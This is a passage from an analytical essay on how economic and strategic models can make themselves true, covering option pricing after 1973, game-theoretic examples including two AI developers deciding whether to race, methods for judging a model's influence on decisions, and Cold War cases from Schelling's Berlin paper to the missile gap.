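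A comparison across 130 years cannot show when prices fell, so Mixon followed the options on one stock, McDonald's, from 1971 to 1990. It was among the first 16 stocks whose options traded on the Chicago exchange. Implied volatility exceeded realised volatility by an average of 16.2 percentage points before the exchange opened and 1.2 points afterwards. Most of the fall came as soon as the exchange opened. There was no sign of a decline beforehand, even though news of the formula was already spreading. There was some evidence of a further fall when regulators relaxed the borrowing rules, but the share price was becoming less volatile at the same time, so this may have been a coincidence. Mixon concludes that the exchange was the main cause, because it let many more people sell options, and that the formula played a supporting role.

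These figures cover only one share. The earlier prices come from options that brokers advertised in newspapers and the later ones from trading on the exchange, so part of the gap may be the difference between what a broker asked and what traders in a competitive market would pay. The effect of the formula is also hard to separate from that of the exchange, because both appeared in 1973 and the exchange's traders were soon using Black's sheets.

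Mixon and MacKenzie also measure different things. Mixon's gap measures whether options as a whole were too expensive, while MacKenzie's test checks whether the prices of options on the same share were consistent with one another. Competition among sellers could have lowered prices generally in 1973, and traders with printed sheets could have removed the inconsistencies over the next few years. This reading seems the most plausible on the available evidence, and it gives the formula a real but narrower effect than is usually attributed to it.

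Even hedging was not new. Mixon found an American journalist in 1846 describing a trader who bought a call and sold half as many shares, which is close to the 52 per cent that the formula gives for the option in the example. Sotiropoulos and Rutterford (2014), in *Performativity and Financial Markets*, describe how London investors at the end of the nineteenth century combined securities to reproduce an option's payoff, and measured risk by something like the average deviation of a share's price. They rely on a pamphlet by a writer named Higgins, which they treat as a record of established practice. Mixon is more cautious, noting Higgins's admission that traders did not really use formal methods like his. Sotiropoulos and Rutterford want to extend performativity to practical knowledge, arguing that traders' rules of thumb also shape markets. They may well be right, but that weakens the case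 for giving the academic formula most of the credit.

### What made the claim testable

Researchers can argue about these details because the evidence on options is unusually good. They have prices from before and after traders adopted the formula, and the formula's prediction is precise enough to be proved wrong. They can also identify the printed sheets that traders used and the trades those sheets recommended. But the cause is still disputed because the exchange and the formula appeared in the same year.

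Nuclear strategy offers little evidence of this kind. No market put a daily price on deterrence, and each superpower had a single arsenal that changed over years for many reasons. Few strategic models predicted anything as exact as equal implied volatilities.

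## When a model can make itself true

Most theories never reshape what they describe, and the partial success of the Black–Scholes formula does not show which others might. Management scholars have argued since 2005 about when theories have this effect. Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2009), in *How and Why Theories Matter*, defended their earlier claim that theories can fulfil themselves through language, norms and institutional design. Suppose a firm's managers learn a theory in which employees work only for money. They start to talk about staff as a cost, come to regard selfishness as normal, and bring in bonuses and surveillance. Employees who used to help one another for nothing may stop, and the theory will then fit the firm better.

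Felin and Foss (2009), in *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-Fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics*, countered that objective reality and human nature limit what a false theory can bring about. For example, some economic theories assume that people are omniscient, and nobody can become omniscient by believing such a theory. Ferraro and colleagues accepted this but thought it proved little, because the same theory may still persuade people to put profit ahead of other values. They also cited a study in which researchers persuaded African-American students at Stanford University that intelligence can grow, and the students earned higher grades the next term. The study suggests that a belief can change results, but it doesn't refute Felin and Foss, since the students must already have been capable of better grades.

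Ferraro and colleagues set three conditions for a theory to make itself true. People must know the theory and be able to act on it, someone must change practices or technology to match it, and its supporters must have the power to make those changes. The first condition seems too strict, because a formula inside a computer program can affect people who have never heard of it.

None of this explains how a theory spreads from a few enthusiasts to everyone else. Marti and Gond (2018), in *When do Theories Become Self-fulfilling?*, propose three steps. People experiment with the theory. Their experiments produce anomalies, meaning visible events that fit the theory but contradict what most people expected. The anomalies then persuade doubters to change their own practice. Two conditions affect each step:

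| Step | What makes it likelier | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Experimentation | Tools that make the theory's concepts measurable; powerful early backers | People ignore the theory, or use it to justify what they already do |
| Anomalies | Effects that outsiders can see; little effort by others to cancel them | The experiments have no effect, or none that bears on the theory |
| Shift in practice | Discontent with the status quo; converts who explain what the anomalies mean | People overlook the anomalies or explain them away |

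In the options market, Black's printed sheets made it easy to experiment. According to Ferraro and colleagues, it also helped that traders had to discuss only one unknown number, while most rival models required estimates of three or more. For Marti and Gond, the anomaly was that traders who used the formula succeeded in a market where people expected the fastest traders to do best. Heavy losses in April 1978 then made other traders unhappy with their old rules of thumb.

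Ethical investment shows how other people can cancel out the effect of an experiment. When ethical investors sell a polluting company's shares, the price falls, but investors who care only about profit can buy them cheaply. The company ends up with different owners and the same access to capital.

The scheme also suggests how Felin and Foss's limit might work in practice. Marti and Gond point out that people who act as if they were omniscient will make mistakes, so their results will not persuade others to do the same.

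Marti and Gond complain of a "success bias" in research on performativity, which mostly covers theories that worked. But the two historical cases they use to illustrate their model, option pricing and the employee welfare programmes of the late nineteenth century, are also successes. All six conditions are matters of degree, and it is easy to find discontent or powerful backers once one knows the outcome. The model is also hard to apply to nuclear deterrence, because the hoped-for result is that nothing happens, and supporters of every theory of deterrence can take credit for that.

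### Choosing between stable outcomes

Merton's imaginary bank failed because its depositors expected it to fail. Marti and Gond (2019), in *How do theories become self-fulfilling?*, compare it with an example from Barnes, in which people hear that a new bank will open. A few of them make small deposits, which makes the bank safer and attracts more deposits. The same bank could thrive or fail, because each depositor does best to stay if they expect the others to stay, and otherwise to withdraw first.

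Guala (2016), in *Performativity Rationalized*, treats performativity as coordination, in which people's beliefs about one another determine which of several equilibria they reach. Mäki had objected that stating an economic theory, unlike making a promise, does not constitute anything. Guala replies that even true performatives work mainly by coordinating beliefs. After a wedding, the guests expect one another to treat the couple as married. He argues that option theory coordinated traders' beliefs in the same way, if MacKenzie's history is right. Coordination probably does not fully explain the options case, because a trader with Black's sheets could hope to profit from inconsistent prices whatever other traders believed.

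Central banks openly try to coordinate beliefs. Boldyrev and Svetlova's *After the Turn* cites two economists who think that central bankers make public statements mainly to get traders to reason as central bankers do. If most firms expect inflation of 2 per cent and raise their prices by that much, inflation will be about 2 per cent.

### Two developers

Suppose two AI developers are in the stag hunt described earlier, with the same invented payoffs. Each gets 4 if both restrain themselves and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Real developers may face a different game.

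If *p* is one developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will restrain, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing 2 + *p*, so restraint is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. The last column of this table shows what racing is worth if the prize for beating a restrained rival is 5 instead of 3:

| Chance that the rival restrains | Value of restraint | Value of racing, prize of 3 | Value of racing, prize of 5 |
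|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2.75 | 4.25 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With a prize of 3, a developer that puts the chance of its rival restraining at 0.75 will restrain too. Then an analyst publishes a model that predicts a race, and the developer lowers its estimate to 0.6. Racing is now slightly better, so it races. If the rival reads the same model and reasons the same way, both race, the prediction comes true, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had restrained.

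The effect depends on where the estimate starts as well as on how far it moves. A model that lowered the estimate from 0.95 to 0.7 would have changed the developer's mind more without changing its behaviour.

The model can lead a developer to race even if the developer doesn't believe it. *Game Theory and the Self-Fulfilling Climate Tragedy* (Kopec, 2016) points out that negotiators who reject a model may still need it to predict rivals who accept it. Suppose our developer thinks the model is nonsense, but sees a one-in-five chance that its rival believes it and will race. If the rival doesn't believe it, the developer still puts the chance of restraint at 0.75. Its overall estimate of the chance of restraint is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so it races. Two developers could both race for this reason, although neither believed the model.

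Larger groups can have thresholds too. *Performative Paternalism* (Ortmann 2025) compares a doctor's warning to a patient with an economist's projection that a bank run will follow if 10 per cent of customers withdraw their money. Unlike the patient, who can decide alone to live more healthily, no single customer decides whether withdrawals reach 10 per cent. Customers who keep hearing the projection may also become so nervous that withdrawals by 5 per cent are enough to start a run, which would make the projection wrong.

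With a prize of 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *p* is the probability that the other developer restrains, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is always at least 1 more than the 4*p* from restraint. Lowering *p* from 0.75 to 0.6 makes both choices worth less, but racing is still better. An optimistic model wouldn't change the choice either. If each developer believed its prediction that the other was certain to restrain, both would still race, and the prediction would be false.

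A model can also change how much its readers think winning is worth. For any prize *w* below 4, the threshold is 2/(6 − *w*). If the developer comes to believe from a report that the prize is 3.5, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.8. A developer with an estimate of 0.75 will then race, even though its view of its rival has not changed.

Once both developers are racing, each gets 2 in either game. Nobody finds out what a developer would have gained by racing against a restrained rival, which is the only payoff that differs between the two games. An analyst who wrongly called the situation a prisoner's dilemma could therefore see the prediction come true even though the model's payoffs were wrong.

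In *Theory Roulette*, Ortmann and Veit describe a similar problem with climate change. They think the available evidence mostly doesn't settle whether climate negotiations are a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The answer depends on how governments weigh the danger of climate catastrophe against the economic advantage of continuing to emit while others cut back.

Game theorists usually model climate negotiations as a tragedy of the commons, in which each country gains by emitting more, whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off. Kopec suspects that this model has helped cause the failed negotiations it predicts. But if the model is right about the payoffs, governments would emit just as much without it, whatever they expected of one another. So his suspicion can be correct only if the model is wrong about the payoffs or has changed what governments want.

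Kopec leans towards the second possibility and suggests that governments have come to value economic output as the model assumes. He notes that after 1992 the number of articles that cited the classic paper on the tragedy and mentioned climate change grew about 81-fold, while total citations of the paper grew about 12-fold. This shows that scholars took up the model, but gives little evidence of whether negotiators did. Kopec accepts that a proper test would require interviewing negotiators and their leaders.

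### Changing the game

A model can make itself true through people's beliefs about their rivals only if the payoffs allow more than one stable outcome. A mistaken forecast can then lead people to one of them. If only one outcome is stable, the model can make itself true only if using it changes the payoffs, the players or the rules. This distinction makes Felin and Foss's limit more precise.

In Marti and Gond's main example, payoffs change. According to some theories, socially responsible companies are more profitable. If enough investors act on these theories, irresponsible companies may have to pay more for capital, which would make responsibility more profitable than before. In the developers' case, a government might decide to reward the winner because of a model of the race. If that raised the prize from 3 to 5, the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance about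 the rival would no longer help.

Experiments with the ultimatum game suggest how a theory might change the players. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Kopec reports that economics students tend both to propose and to accept more lopsided splits than other students do. Their proposals may reflect a belief about other people, since a player who expects the other to accept can safely ask for more. But a player responding to an offer does not need to predict what the other will do, so if studying economics is the cause, it has changed what the students are willing to accept. The subject may instead attract people who already behave this way, since in a Swiss field study cited by Ferraro and colleagues, business students gave less to needy students from the beginning of their studies.

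Economists who design auctions change the auctions' rules. Ortmann notes that bidders often use the designers' models to predict one another, so a model can affect both the auction and how bidders behave in it. But *Questioning the performativity thesis* (2009) argues that the American spectrum auctions did not make auction theory true in any meaningful way. Designers can set the rules for bidding without determining what bidders want or how well they calculate.

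New rules can also make beliefs matter where they did not before. Ortmann and Veit point out that a prisoner's dilemma can have many equilibria if the players meet repeatedly. Suppose the two developers, with a prize of 5, choose again each year, and there is always a 50 per cent chance of another year. Each restrains until the other races, and then races for good. Continued restraint is worth 4 + 2 + 1 and so on, or 8 in total. Racing at once is worth 5 in the first year and an expected total of 2 from all later years, or 7 in total. Restraint is therefore stable, and stays so as long as the chance of another year is at least one in three. But racing every year is also stable, because a developer that expects its rival to race can do no better than to race too. A published forecast could again influence which of these happens.

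People can also get stuck in an outcome that is not an equilibrium, because nobody tests the belief that keeps them there. Ferraro and colleagues cite a result by the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer about managers in an industry with only a few firms. If the managers believe the market is fully competitive, they will produce as much as competitive firms would, and the price will fall to the cost of making one more unit. Suppose two firms each make 6 units at $2 a unit, and the market price is $14 minus $1 for every unit sold. The price is then $2 and neither firm makes a profit. Either could earn $9 by cutting its output to 3, which would raise the price to $5. But managers who think they cannot affect the price have no reason to try, and the $2 price is consistent with their belief. Two governments could likewise remain in an arms race because neither tests whether the other would answer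 restraint with restraint.

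## How to tell whether a model influenced a decision

A model that meets every condition for changing people's behaviour may still not change it. A model influenced a particular decision if, without the model, the decision would have differed in content, timing or scale. Suppose a government orders 400 submarine missiles after its officials study a model of nuclear war. The model had some influence if the government would otherwise have bought land-based missiles, ordered the submarine missiles two years later, or ordered only 300. If the government would have placed the same order in the same month anyway, the model had no influence, however carefully the officials studied it. This test applies MacKenzie's concept of effective performativity to a single decision.

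Whether a decision would have been different without a model depends on what is removed, which could be one memo, everything its author wrote, or the whole theory behind it. If three advisers were about to send a president the same argument, removing one adviser's memo would change nothing, but removing the argument from all three might change a great deal. People who disagree about the Cold War strategists' influence are sometimes imagining different things removed.

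It is much easier to show that officials had access to a model than that it influenced their decision. *July–August 1961*, from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, describes the markings on government papers about Berlin. A telegram from Moscow is marked "DR saw Sat", presumably meaning that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, saw it on Saturday. Another paper has a note that it was sent to Hyannis Port, where President Kennedy spent weekends, but the note doesn't show that he saw it.

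A policymaker may praise a document and still not adopt it. Early in 1962 Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, produced a 193-page draft of a basic national security policy. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, Kennedy read it, thought it "quite a good paper" and wanted everyone to study it. Rostow was still promoting a version in November 1963, but Kennedy never adopted any version. The draft may have affected Kennedy's thinking without leaving a trace, but his praise is not evidence that it did.

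Citations and shared vocabulary do not prove that a model influenced a decision. An official may cite a famous theorist to impress a committee, and two officials may both talk about "sending signals" because they lived through the same crisis. Legitimation is the hardest to tell apart from influence, because officials who use a model to defend a decision they had already made leave the same documents as officials whom the model persuaded.

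### Weighing a document

Historians and political scientists often use process tracing, which means reconstructing the steps that led to a decision and asking what evidence to expect if each explanation were right. A hoop test looks for evidence that would almost certainly exist if an explanation were right. For example, if a memo changed a minister's mind, it must have reached the minister, directly or through someone else, before the decision. Failing this test nearly rules the memo out, but passing it proves little, because ministers receive many memos. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very unlikely to exist unless the explanation were right, such as a note in which the minister credits the memo with a change of mind. Such a note is strong evidence, but its absence means little because ministers rarely write them.

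Bayes's rule puts numbers on this. Let *H* be the claim that the memo mattered and *E* the evidence. Then

P(*H* given *E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* if *H*) / [P(*H*) × P(*E* if *H*) + P(not *H*) × P(*E* if not *H*)]

Suppose a historian starts by giving the memo a 0.3 chance of having mattered, then finds a letter in which an aide drafting the minister's order asks the memo's author for the calculations. Such a letter would exist with probability 0.6 if the memo mattered and 0.1 if it did not. The new probability is 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72. The table compares the letter with the other two tests, using invented probabilities and assuming the historian would find any evidence that existed.

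| Evidence | Chance of it if the memo mattered | Chance of it if not | Chance the memo mattered, if found | Chance the memo mattered, if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test: the memo arrived in time | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| The aide's letter | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Smoking gun: the minister's note | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

People most often go wrong by noticing how well a document fits with influence and forgetting to ask how likely it would have been without any, which is the second column of numbers. If aides routinely asked every author for calculations, so that the letter would exist with probability 0.4 even if the memo did not matter, finding it would raise the historian's estimate of the probability that the memo mattered only from 0.3 to 0.39.

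Another danger is counting the same evidence twice. A second letter that was independent and equally strong evidence would raise the estimate from 0.72 to 0.94, but a copy of the first letter in another archive should leave it at 0.72. The result also depends on the starting estimate, so a sceptic who began at 0.1 would reach only 0.4 after reading the aide's letter. The two historians can't settle such a disagreement by arithmetic, but they can use it to find out whether they disagree about the letter or about how often memos matter in general.

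### Drafts, interviews, surveys and experiments

Dating drafts helps rule out candidates, because a paper cannot have caused a decision made before it was written. Officials may have known the idea before the date on the final copy, and the usual mistake is to overlook this. The author may have argued the same case over dinner a month earlier, or picked it up from the officials who later received the paper.

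Tracing a phrase from one document to another works best when the phrase is unusual. If an analyst's misspelling or peculiar number turns up in a government order, somebody almost certainly copied it. "Flexible response" is much less useful, because much of Washington was using it by mid-1961. Officials can also adopt a phrase without the argument behind it, or rewrite an argument in their own words.

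In interviews, participants can describe conversations that nobody wrote down. *Living in the Question?* (Gould 2003) contains transcripts from a Harvard project on the Berlin crisis, in which former officials and advisers were questioned with scholars present and declassified papers available. The project called this method critical oral history. It grew out of similar work on the Cuban missile crisis, and Gould reproduces two scholars' warning that faulty memories had several times sent researchers on "wild goose chases" during that earlier work.

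Surveys cover more people but collect only general judgements. In *What Do Policymakers Want From Us?* (2014), the political scientists Paul Avey and Michael Desch surveyed current and former senior American national security officials. The officials said they followed academic research, but many doubted the usefulness of its more technical methods, including formal models. This is some evidence that game theory does not directly guide decisions. But officials may not know where their ideas came from, and an official who finds formal models useless may still have learned a model's conclusion from a newspaper.

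One can also compare similar decisions made with and without a model, as Mixon compared option prices before and after 1973. For Berlin, the obvious comparison is between American plans in 1961 and those from 1958 and 1959, an earlier stage of the same dispute, but the president, his advisers and both sides' missile forces had all changed in between.

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing who receives the research. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), the economist Jonas Hjort and three co-authors invited randomly chosen Brazilian mayors to a session about research on a simple policy of sending reminder letters to taxpayers. The invitation made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the policy. Because the two groups of mayors were otherwise alike on average, the uninvited mayors show what the invited ones would have done without an invitation.

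Even this result leaves individual decisions uncertain. Suppose that 30 in every 100 municipalities would send the letters without an invitation and 40 in every 100 do so with one. If the research didn't discourage any municipality from sending letters, it changed the decision in only a quarter of the invited municipalities that sent them. Even if a historian found that the mayor of one such municipality had attended the session and quoted the research, the municipality would probably have sent the letters anyway. Reminder letters are also cheap, and a mayor can order them without asking rivals or generals, so we can infer little from this result about how much research would affect a war plan. Nobody can randomly assign nuclear strategies to presidents to measure that effect directly.

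### Memoirs, secrecy and ideas that nobody cites

Strategists tend to remember the officials who read their work and have less reason to write about the papers nobody read. Officials, by contrast, are tempted to present borrowed ideas as their own. Interviews and memoirs are therefore more useful when they go against the speaker's interest, as when a strategist admits to having had no effect.

Secrecy makes missing evidence harder to interpret. Gavin counts nuclear decisions among the most secret activities of any government, and notes that official language about nuclear weapons is often too sanitised to reveal much. Suppose the archive in the earlier example keeps half its files closed, chosen without regard to their contents. Finding the aide's letter would still raise the historian's estimate to 0.72, but not finding it would lower the estimate only to 0.24, instead of 0.16, because the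 letter could be in a closed file. Secrecy can also make published strategists seem more influential than they were, because their books are public while evidence for a rival explanation, such as an intelligence briefing or a private bargain between two services, may still be closed.

Some governments also write less down. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, reportedly told colleagues in 1961 that they could find the actual policy towards a country by adding up the actions the president had approved, or by asking the White House staff how the president felt. According to the Office of the Historian, Kennedy's White House had little interest in general policy statements, where a theory would be easiest to recognise.

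An idea can also spread so widely that nobody thinks to cite it. Early in 1961 McNamara chose to speed up the production of submarine missiles rather than Minuteman because the submarines were invulnerable. He may have absorbed RAND's work on vulnerability without knowing its source, or he may have seen for himself that a submarine is hard to find. In such cases it helps to look back to a time when officials did not reason this way and see who first objected. Otherwise a historian can treat the absence of citations as proof that a theory had triumphed, and no evidence could count against that claim.

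### Schelling's Berlin paper

In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers until the end of the year to settle the status of West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. Their troops there could not have held out for long in a conventional war. According to Gould's summary of "Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis", a short paper dated 5 July, Schelling argued that the role of nuclear weapons in Europe was to confront the enemy with a higher level of risk rather than to win a grand nuclear campaign. He thought that if the United States used any, it should do so mainly to influence the Soviet command rather than to destroy tactical targets.

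The paper easily passes the test of access. Bundy's papers include a copy, in a White House file on Berlin for 19 to 22 July, and Gould reports that the paper circulated widely in the government before Schelling published a version in 1962. Even proof that Kennedy had read and admired it would add little evidence that it influenced his decisions, as Rostow's experience shows.

Schelling's paper is unlikely to have caused the administration's move away from relying on nuclear weapons, because that move began months earlier. In February McNamara had already proposed to make non-nuclear warfare the main mission of American forces overseas, and a Pentagon draft in May had emphasised responses short of nuclear weapons. After a meeting at Hyannis Port on 8 July, only three days after the date on Schelling's paper, Taylor (1961), in *Memorandum From the President's Military Representative (Taylor)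 to President Kennedy*, recorded that McNamara would prepare a defence plan for Berlin which assumed that the United States would not rely mainly on atomic weapons.

A fairer test is whether the decision reflected the distinctive idea in Schelling's paper, the use of a few nuclear weapons as a message. An interest in what Soviet leaders believed is too general to show the paper's influence, since Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, had advised Kennedy in late June on how to overcome Soviet disbelief that the United States would fight a nuclear war over Berlin. But *Report by Dean Acheson* treated the use of nuclear weapons as a sign that deterrence had failed, while Schelling thought a limited use could still persuade the other side to stop.

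This idea does appear in government documents from that autumn. In October the CIA (1961) estimated how Moscow and other governments would react if the United States made "certain selective uses" of nuclear weapons after small-scale fighting broke out over access to Berlin. Later that month Kennedy approved a plan for a Berlin conflict, National Security Action Memorandum 109. If conventional fighting failed, the plan's first nuclear option was a selective attack whose main purpose was to demonstrate the will to use nuclear weapons. Attacks to gain a tactical advantage came second, and general nuclear war third.

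The order of these options is close to Schelling's argument. This is the best evidence that his paper mattered, but other people were also thinking about limited nuclear attacks, which weakens it. On 5 September Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, sent Taylor a memo called "Strategic Air Planning and Berlin", which the National Security Archive has published. Kaysen wanted an alternative to the existing all-out war plan, and suggested a much smaller first strike on Soviet long-range nuclear forces. His plan was limited, like Schelling's idea, but the two look less alike than that suggests because Kaysen's aim was to destroy weapons. Not everyone who saw the argument for limited use accepted it. According to *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, a chapter of a biography of Paul Nitze, Nitze opposed limited nuclear options for defending West Berlin, although he was the senior Pentagon official working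 on the plans.

Schelling had other ways to reach the same people. He and a colleague, Alan Ferguson, ran two crisis games at Camp David, on 8–11 September and from 29 September to 1 October, in which officials played the American and Soviet sides. Kaysen took part in the first, three days after the date on his memo, so the game cannot have inspired the memo. If a player later favoured a nuclear demonstration, a historian would have to work out whether the idea came from the paper, a game, a conversation with Schelling or somewhere else.

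The games also gave officials a reason to doubt the paper. Schelling recalled that each team chose its moves carefully to send a message, and that the other team missed much of it, even though both teams were American. If a team from the same government could misread a troop movement, the Soviet command might also have misread a nuclear explosion meant as a signal. Schelling and Ferguson also struggled to keep the crisis going, and the players never came close to using the bombers.

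More than 25 years later, Schelling recalled that one of his documents about risk in Europe, probably this paper or a version of it, had been copied about a thousand times as "something like a 'McNamara Bible'". He said that McNamara had read it as a strong case against French nuclear weapons. Schelling also saw much of it in McNamara's 1962 "No Cities" speech, especially the emphasis on central control. If this is right, McNamara valued the paper for something other than its main argument, and he may have distributed it because he already agreed. Schelling was less definite about the games. He had briefed nobody beyond the players, but thought that the lessons had "somehow reached the State Department" and then the White House.

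The Office of the Historian's index to the official documents on the Berlin crisis of 1961 and 1962 lists Schelling on only three pages, 170 to 172. Henry Kissinger, another Harvard professor advising the government, appears in seven places. This is only weak evidence that Schelling's role was small, because editors choose which documents to print. His paper probably helped shape how officials described the first use of nuclear weapons in a plan that nobody carried out, but there is little sign that it changed the forces the United States had or sent to Europe.

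### The bombing of North Vietnam

A more serious charge against Schelling is that his theory of coercion helped cause the American bombing of North Vietnam. When Schelling won the Nobel prize in 2005, the journalist Fred Kaplan wrote that he had played a "crucial role" in formulating the strategies that took the United States into the war. Kaplan meant "controlled escalation" and "punitive bombing", in which each attack is intended to hurt the enemy enough to change its behaviour, while the attacker keeps more severe attacks in reserve. History News Network's *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War* reproduces the article.

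The sociologist Todd Gitlin, who was a subject in one of Schelling's experiments in 1961, drew a similar connection. He and his opponent agreed to stop playing while both were ahead, but he supposed that most other subjects had taught Schelling the value of a harder, zero-sum approach, and that this led to the bombing. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005), an American politics blog, replied that Gitlin had misread Schelling and exaggerated Schelling's part in the war. The reply seems right about the experiment at least, since Schelling was best known for arguing that international conflicts are hardly ever zero-sum.

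Kaplan's case is better because he names a person who could have brought the theory into the Pentagon. John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, had known Schelling at Harvard. In Kaplan's account, McNaughton went to Schelling in 1964 to ask how bombing might make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. They could not work out what the United States should ask North Vietnam to do, or how anyone would know it had complied. But Schelling concluded that a bombing campaign should last no more than three weeks, because if it had not worked by then it never would.

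President Johnson began the sustained bombing on 2 March 1965, and it continued, with pauses, until late 1968. So Schelling's most specific advice had no visible effect on how long the campaign lasted. His theory may still have influenced officials, who could have kept the idea of gradual pressure and dropped the conditions he attached to it. But critics who blame the theory then need evidence that officials got the idea of gradual pressure from Schelling.

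American officials could have drawn the idea of gradual escalation from sources other than bargaining theory. According to *The Air Wars in Vietnam* (2025), a chapter in an academic history of the war, Johnson initially thought that gradually increasing attacks might break the North's morale. He also feared that heavier bombing would bring China into the war, as had happened in Korea, and this reason for restraint did not come from bargaining theory. In *Tempered by war*, Basha i Novosejt and McNulty (2022) look instead to the military experience of McNaughton, Rostow and the State Department's Roger Hilsman, who all played key roles in the escalation. Rostow, for example, had helped to choose bombing targets in Europe during the Second World War.

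Events may also have influenced the theory. Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, worked for McNaughton while the government was planning the bombing. In his 1970 draft *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, he suggested that some officials may have been copying what they saw as successful coercion in the Cuban missile crisis. He added that the crises over Berlin and Cuba had partly stimulated Schelling's and Kahn's writings on crisis management. If so, the bombing and the theory could resemble each other because officials and theorists had drawn similar lessons from the same events. The dates fit this explanation in that *Arms and Influence*, Schelling's fullest account of his theory of coercion, appeared in 1966, a year after the bombing began, though *The Strategy of Conflict* and his conversations with McNaughton came earlier.

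The evidence suggests that McNaughton had access to Schelling's ideas, and they plausibly helped him explain a policy of gradual pressure to his colleagues. It does not show that without them Johnson would have refused to bomb, or would have bombed much more heavily. Comparing drafts of McNaughton's bombing proposals from before and after the 1964 conversation would be a better test of influence than looking for resemblances between the campaign and Schelling's books.

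## Worst-case analysis and the missile gap

Albert Wohlstetter has a stronger claim than Schelling to have influenced the size of the American nuclear force, because officials used his way of counting when they decided how many missiles to buy. In 1954 he and three RAND colleagues finished a study of bases for the Strategic Air Command, which flew the Air Force's nuclear bombers. Bombers could reach their targets quickly and cheaply from bases near the Soviet Union, but the team estimated that relying on those bases would leave few bombers if the Soviet Union attacked first. They recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases mainly for refuelling.

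Four years later, Wohlstetter (1958) applied the same test to deterrence in general. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* argued that "to deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it", so a government should count the weapons it would have left after a well-planned surprise attack, not all the weapons it owns. He was responding to most commentators, who believed that two enemies with nuclear weapons would deter each other almost automatically.

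Wohlstetter's targets included the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that even with ten thousand missiles the Russians would be mad to attack a country with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter pointed out that Rovere was assuming the ten bombs would reach Russia. He put a bomber's chance of surviving such an attack, even in an extremely strong shelter, at about one in a million. With a thousand missiles aimed at each bomber, each missile needs only a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying it to produce that result.

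Survival was one of six hurdles Wohlstetter listed for a retaliatory force. The force must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the defences, and destroy its targets despite any shelters. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 per cent of 1,000 bombers survive, 80 per cent of the survivors receive the order, 90 per cent of those reach enemy territory, half of those get past the defences, and 80 per cent of those destroy their targets. Only about 86 of the original 1,000 bombers would then destroy their targets.

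Wohlstetter also mocked what he called "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies". Some writers assumed, for example, that Soviet bombers would fly over the Arctic through the American radar line, which would give plenty of warning. He wanted planners to assume the attack that a sensible Soviet planner would choose. This is worst-case analysis of how an enemy would use its weapons. It can be combined with a low or high estimate of how many weapons the enemy has, and in the late 1950s American planners used a high one.

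### From the bomber gap to 10 to 25 launchers

The Gaither report, which a government-appointed committee gave to President Eisenhower in November 1957, is an early example. In a panel discussion transcribed in the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Fred Kaplan said the committee feared a "year of maximum danger", which he believes was 1961. By then the Soviet Union might have several hundred long-range missiles, while the United States would have a few dozen and still rely mainly on bombers. A surprise attack could leave too few bombers to retaliate in strength. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* came a year too late to influence the committee, but the base study was already three years old. The committee recommended protecting the bombers better and building many more missiles, two measures that can affect an arms race very differently.

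The fear of Soviet missiles followed a fear of Soviet bombers. In 1956 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 500 long-range bombers by 1961. The estimate was too high partly because of a 1955 air show where, according to the historian Timothy Naftali, the Soviet air force repeatedly flew the same bombers past the foreign attachés. CIA economists then showed that Soviet factories could not be producing nearly that many. In Kaplan's account, most analysts assumed that Moscow wanted the ability to disarm the United States, so they concluded that it must be building missiles instead and kept the figure of 500.

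The first Soviet test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), in August 1957, and the launch of the satellite Sputnik that October made this plausible. A CIA history reproduced in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* dates the missile-gap controversy to an intelligence estimate of December 1957, which described the Soviet programme as possibly on a "crash" basis. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs, and by June a CIA paper treated this as fact.

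American analysts had almost no evidence to check it against. Eisenhower stopped U-2 spy plane flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, and after the flights resumed they still missed most of the places where missiles might be. In August 1960 the US intelligence agencies admitted that they had no direct evidence of the rate of Soviet production and could not identify any operational launch site away from the test ranges. Instead, they offered three illustrative programmes. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* reproduces these and names the supporters of each.

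That same month the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. As coverage improved, one suspected missile site after another turned out to be something else. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, as the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records. The Air Force dissented. The figures are for operational ICBM launchers:

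| Estimate | Mid- to late 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960, Army and Navy | about 50 | 200 |
| August 1960, director of central intelligence | between 50 and 200 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | about 200 | 700 |
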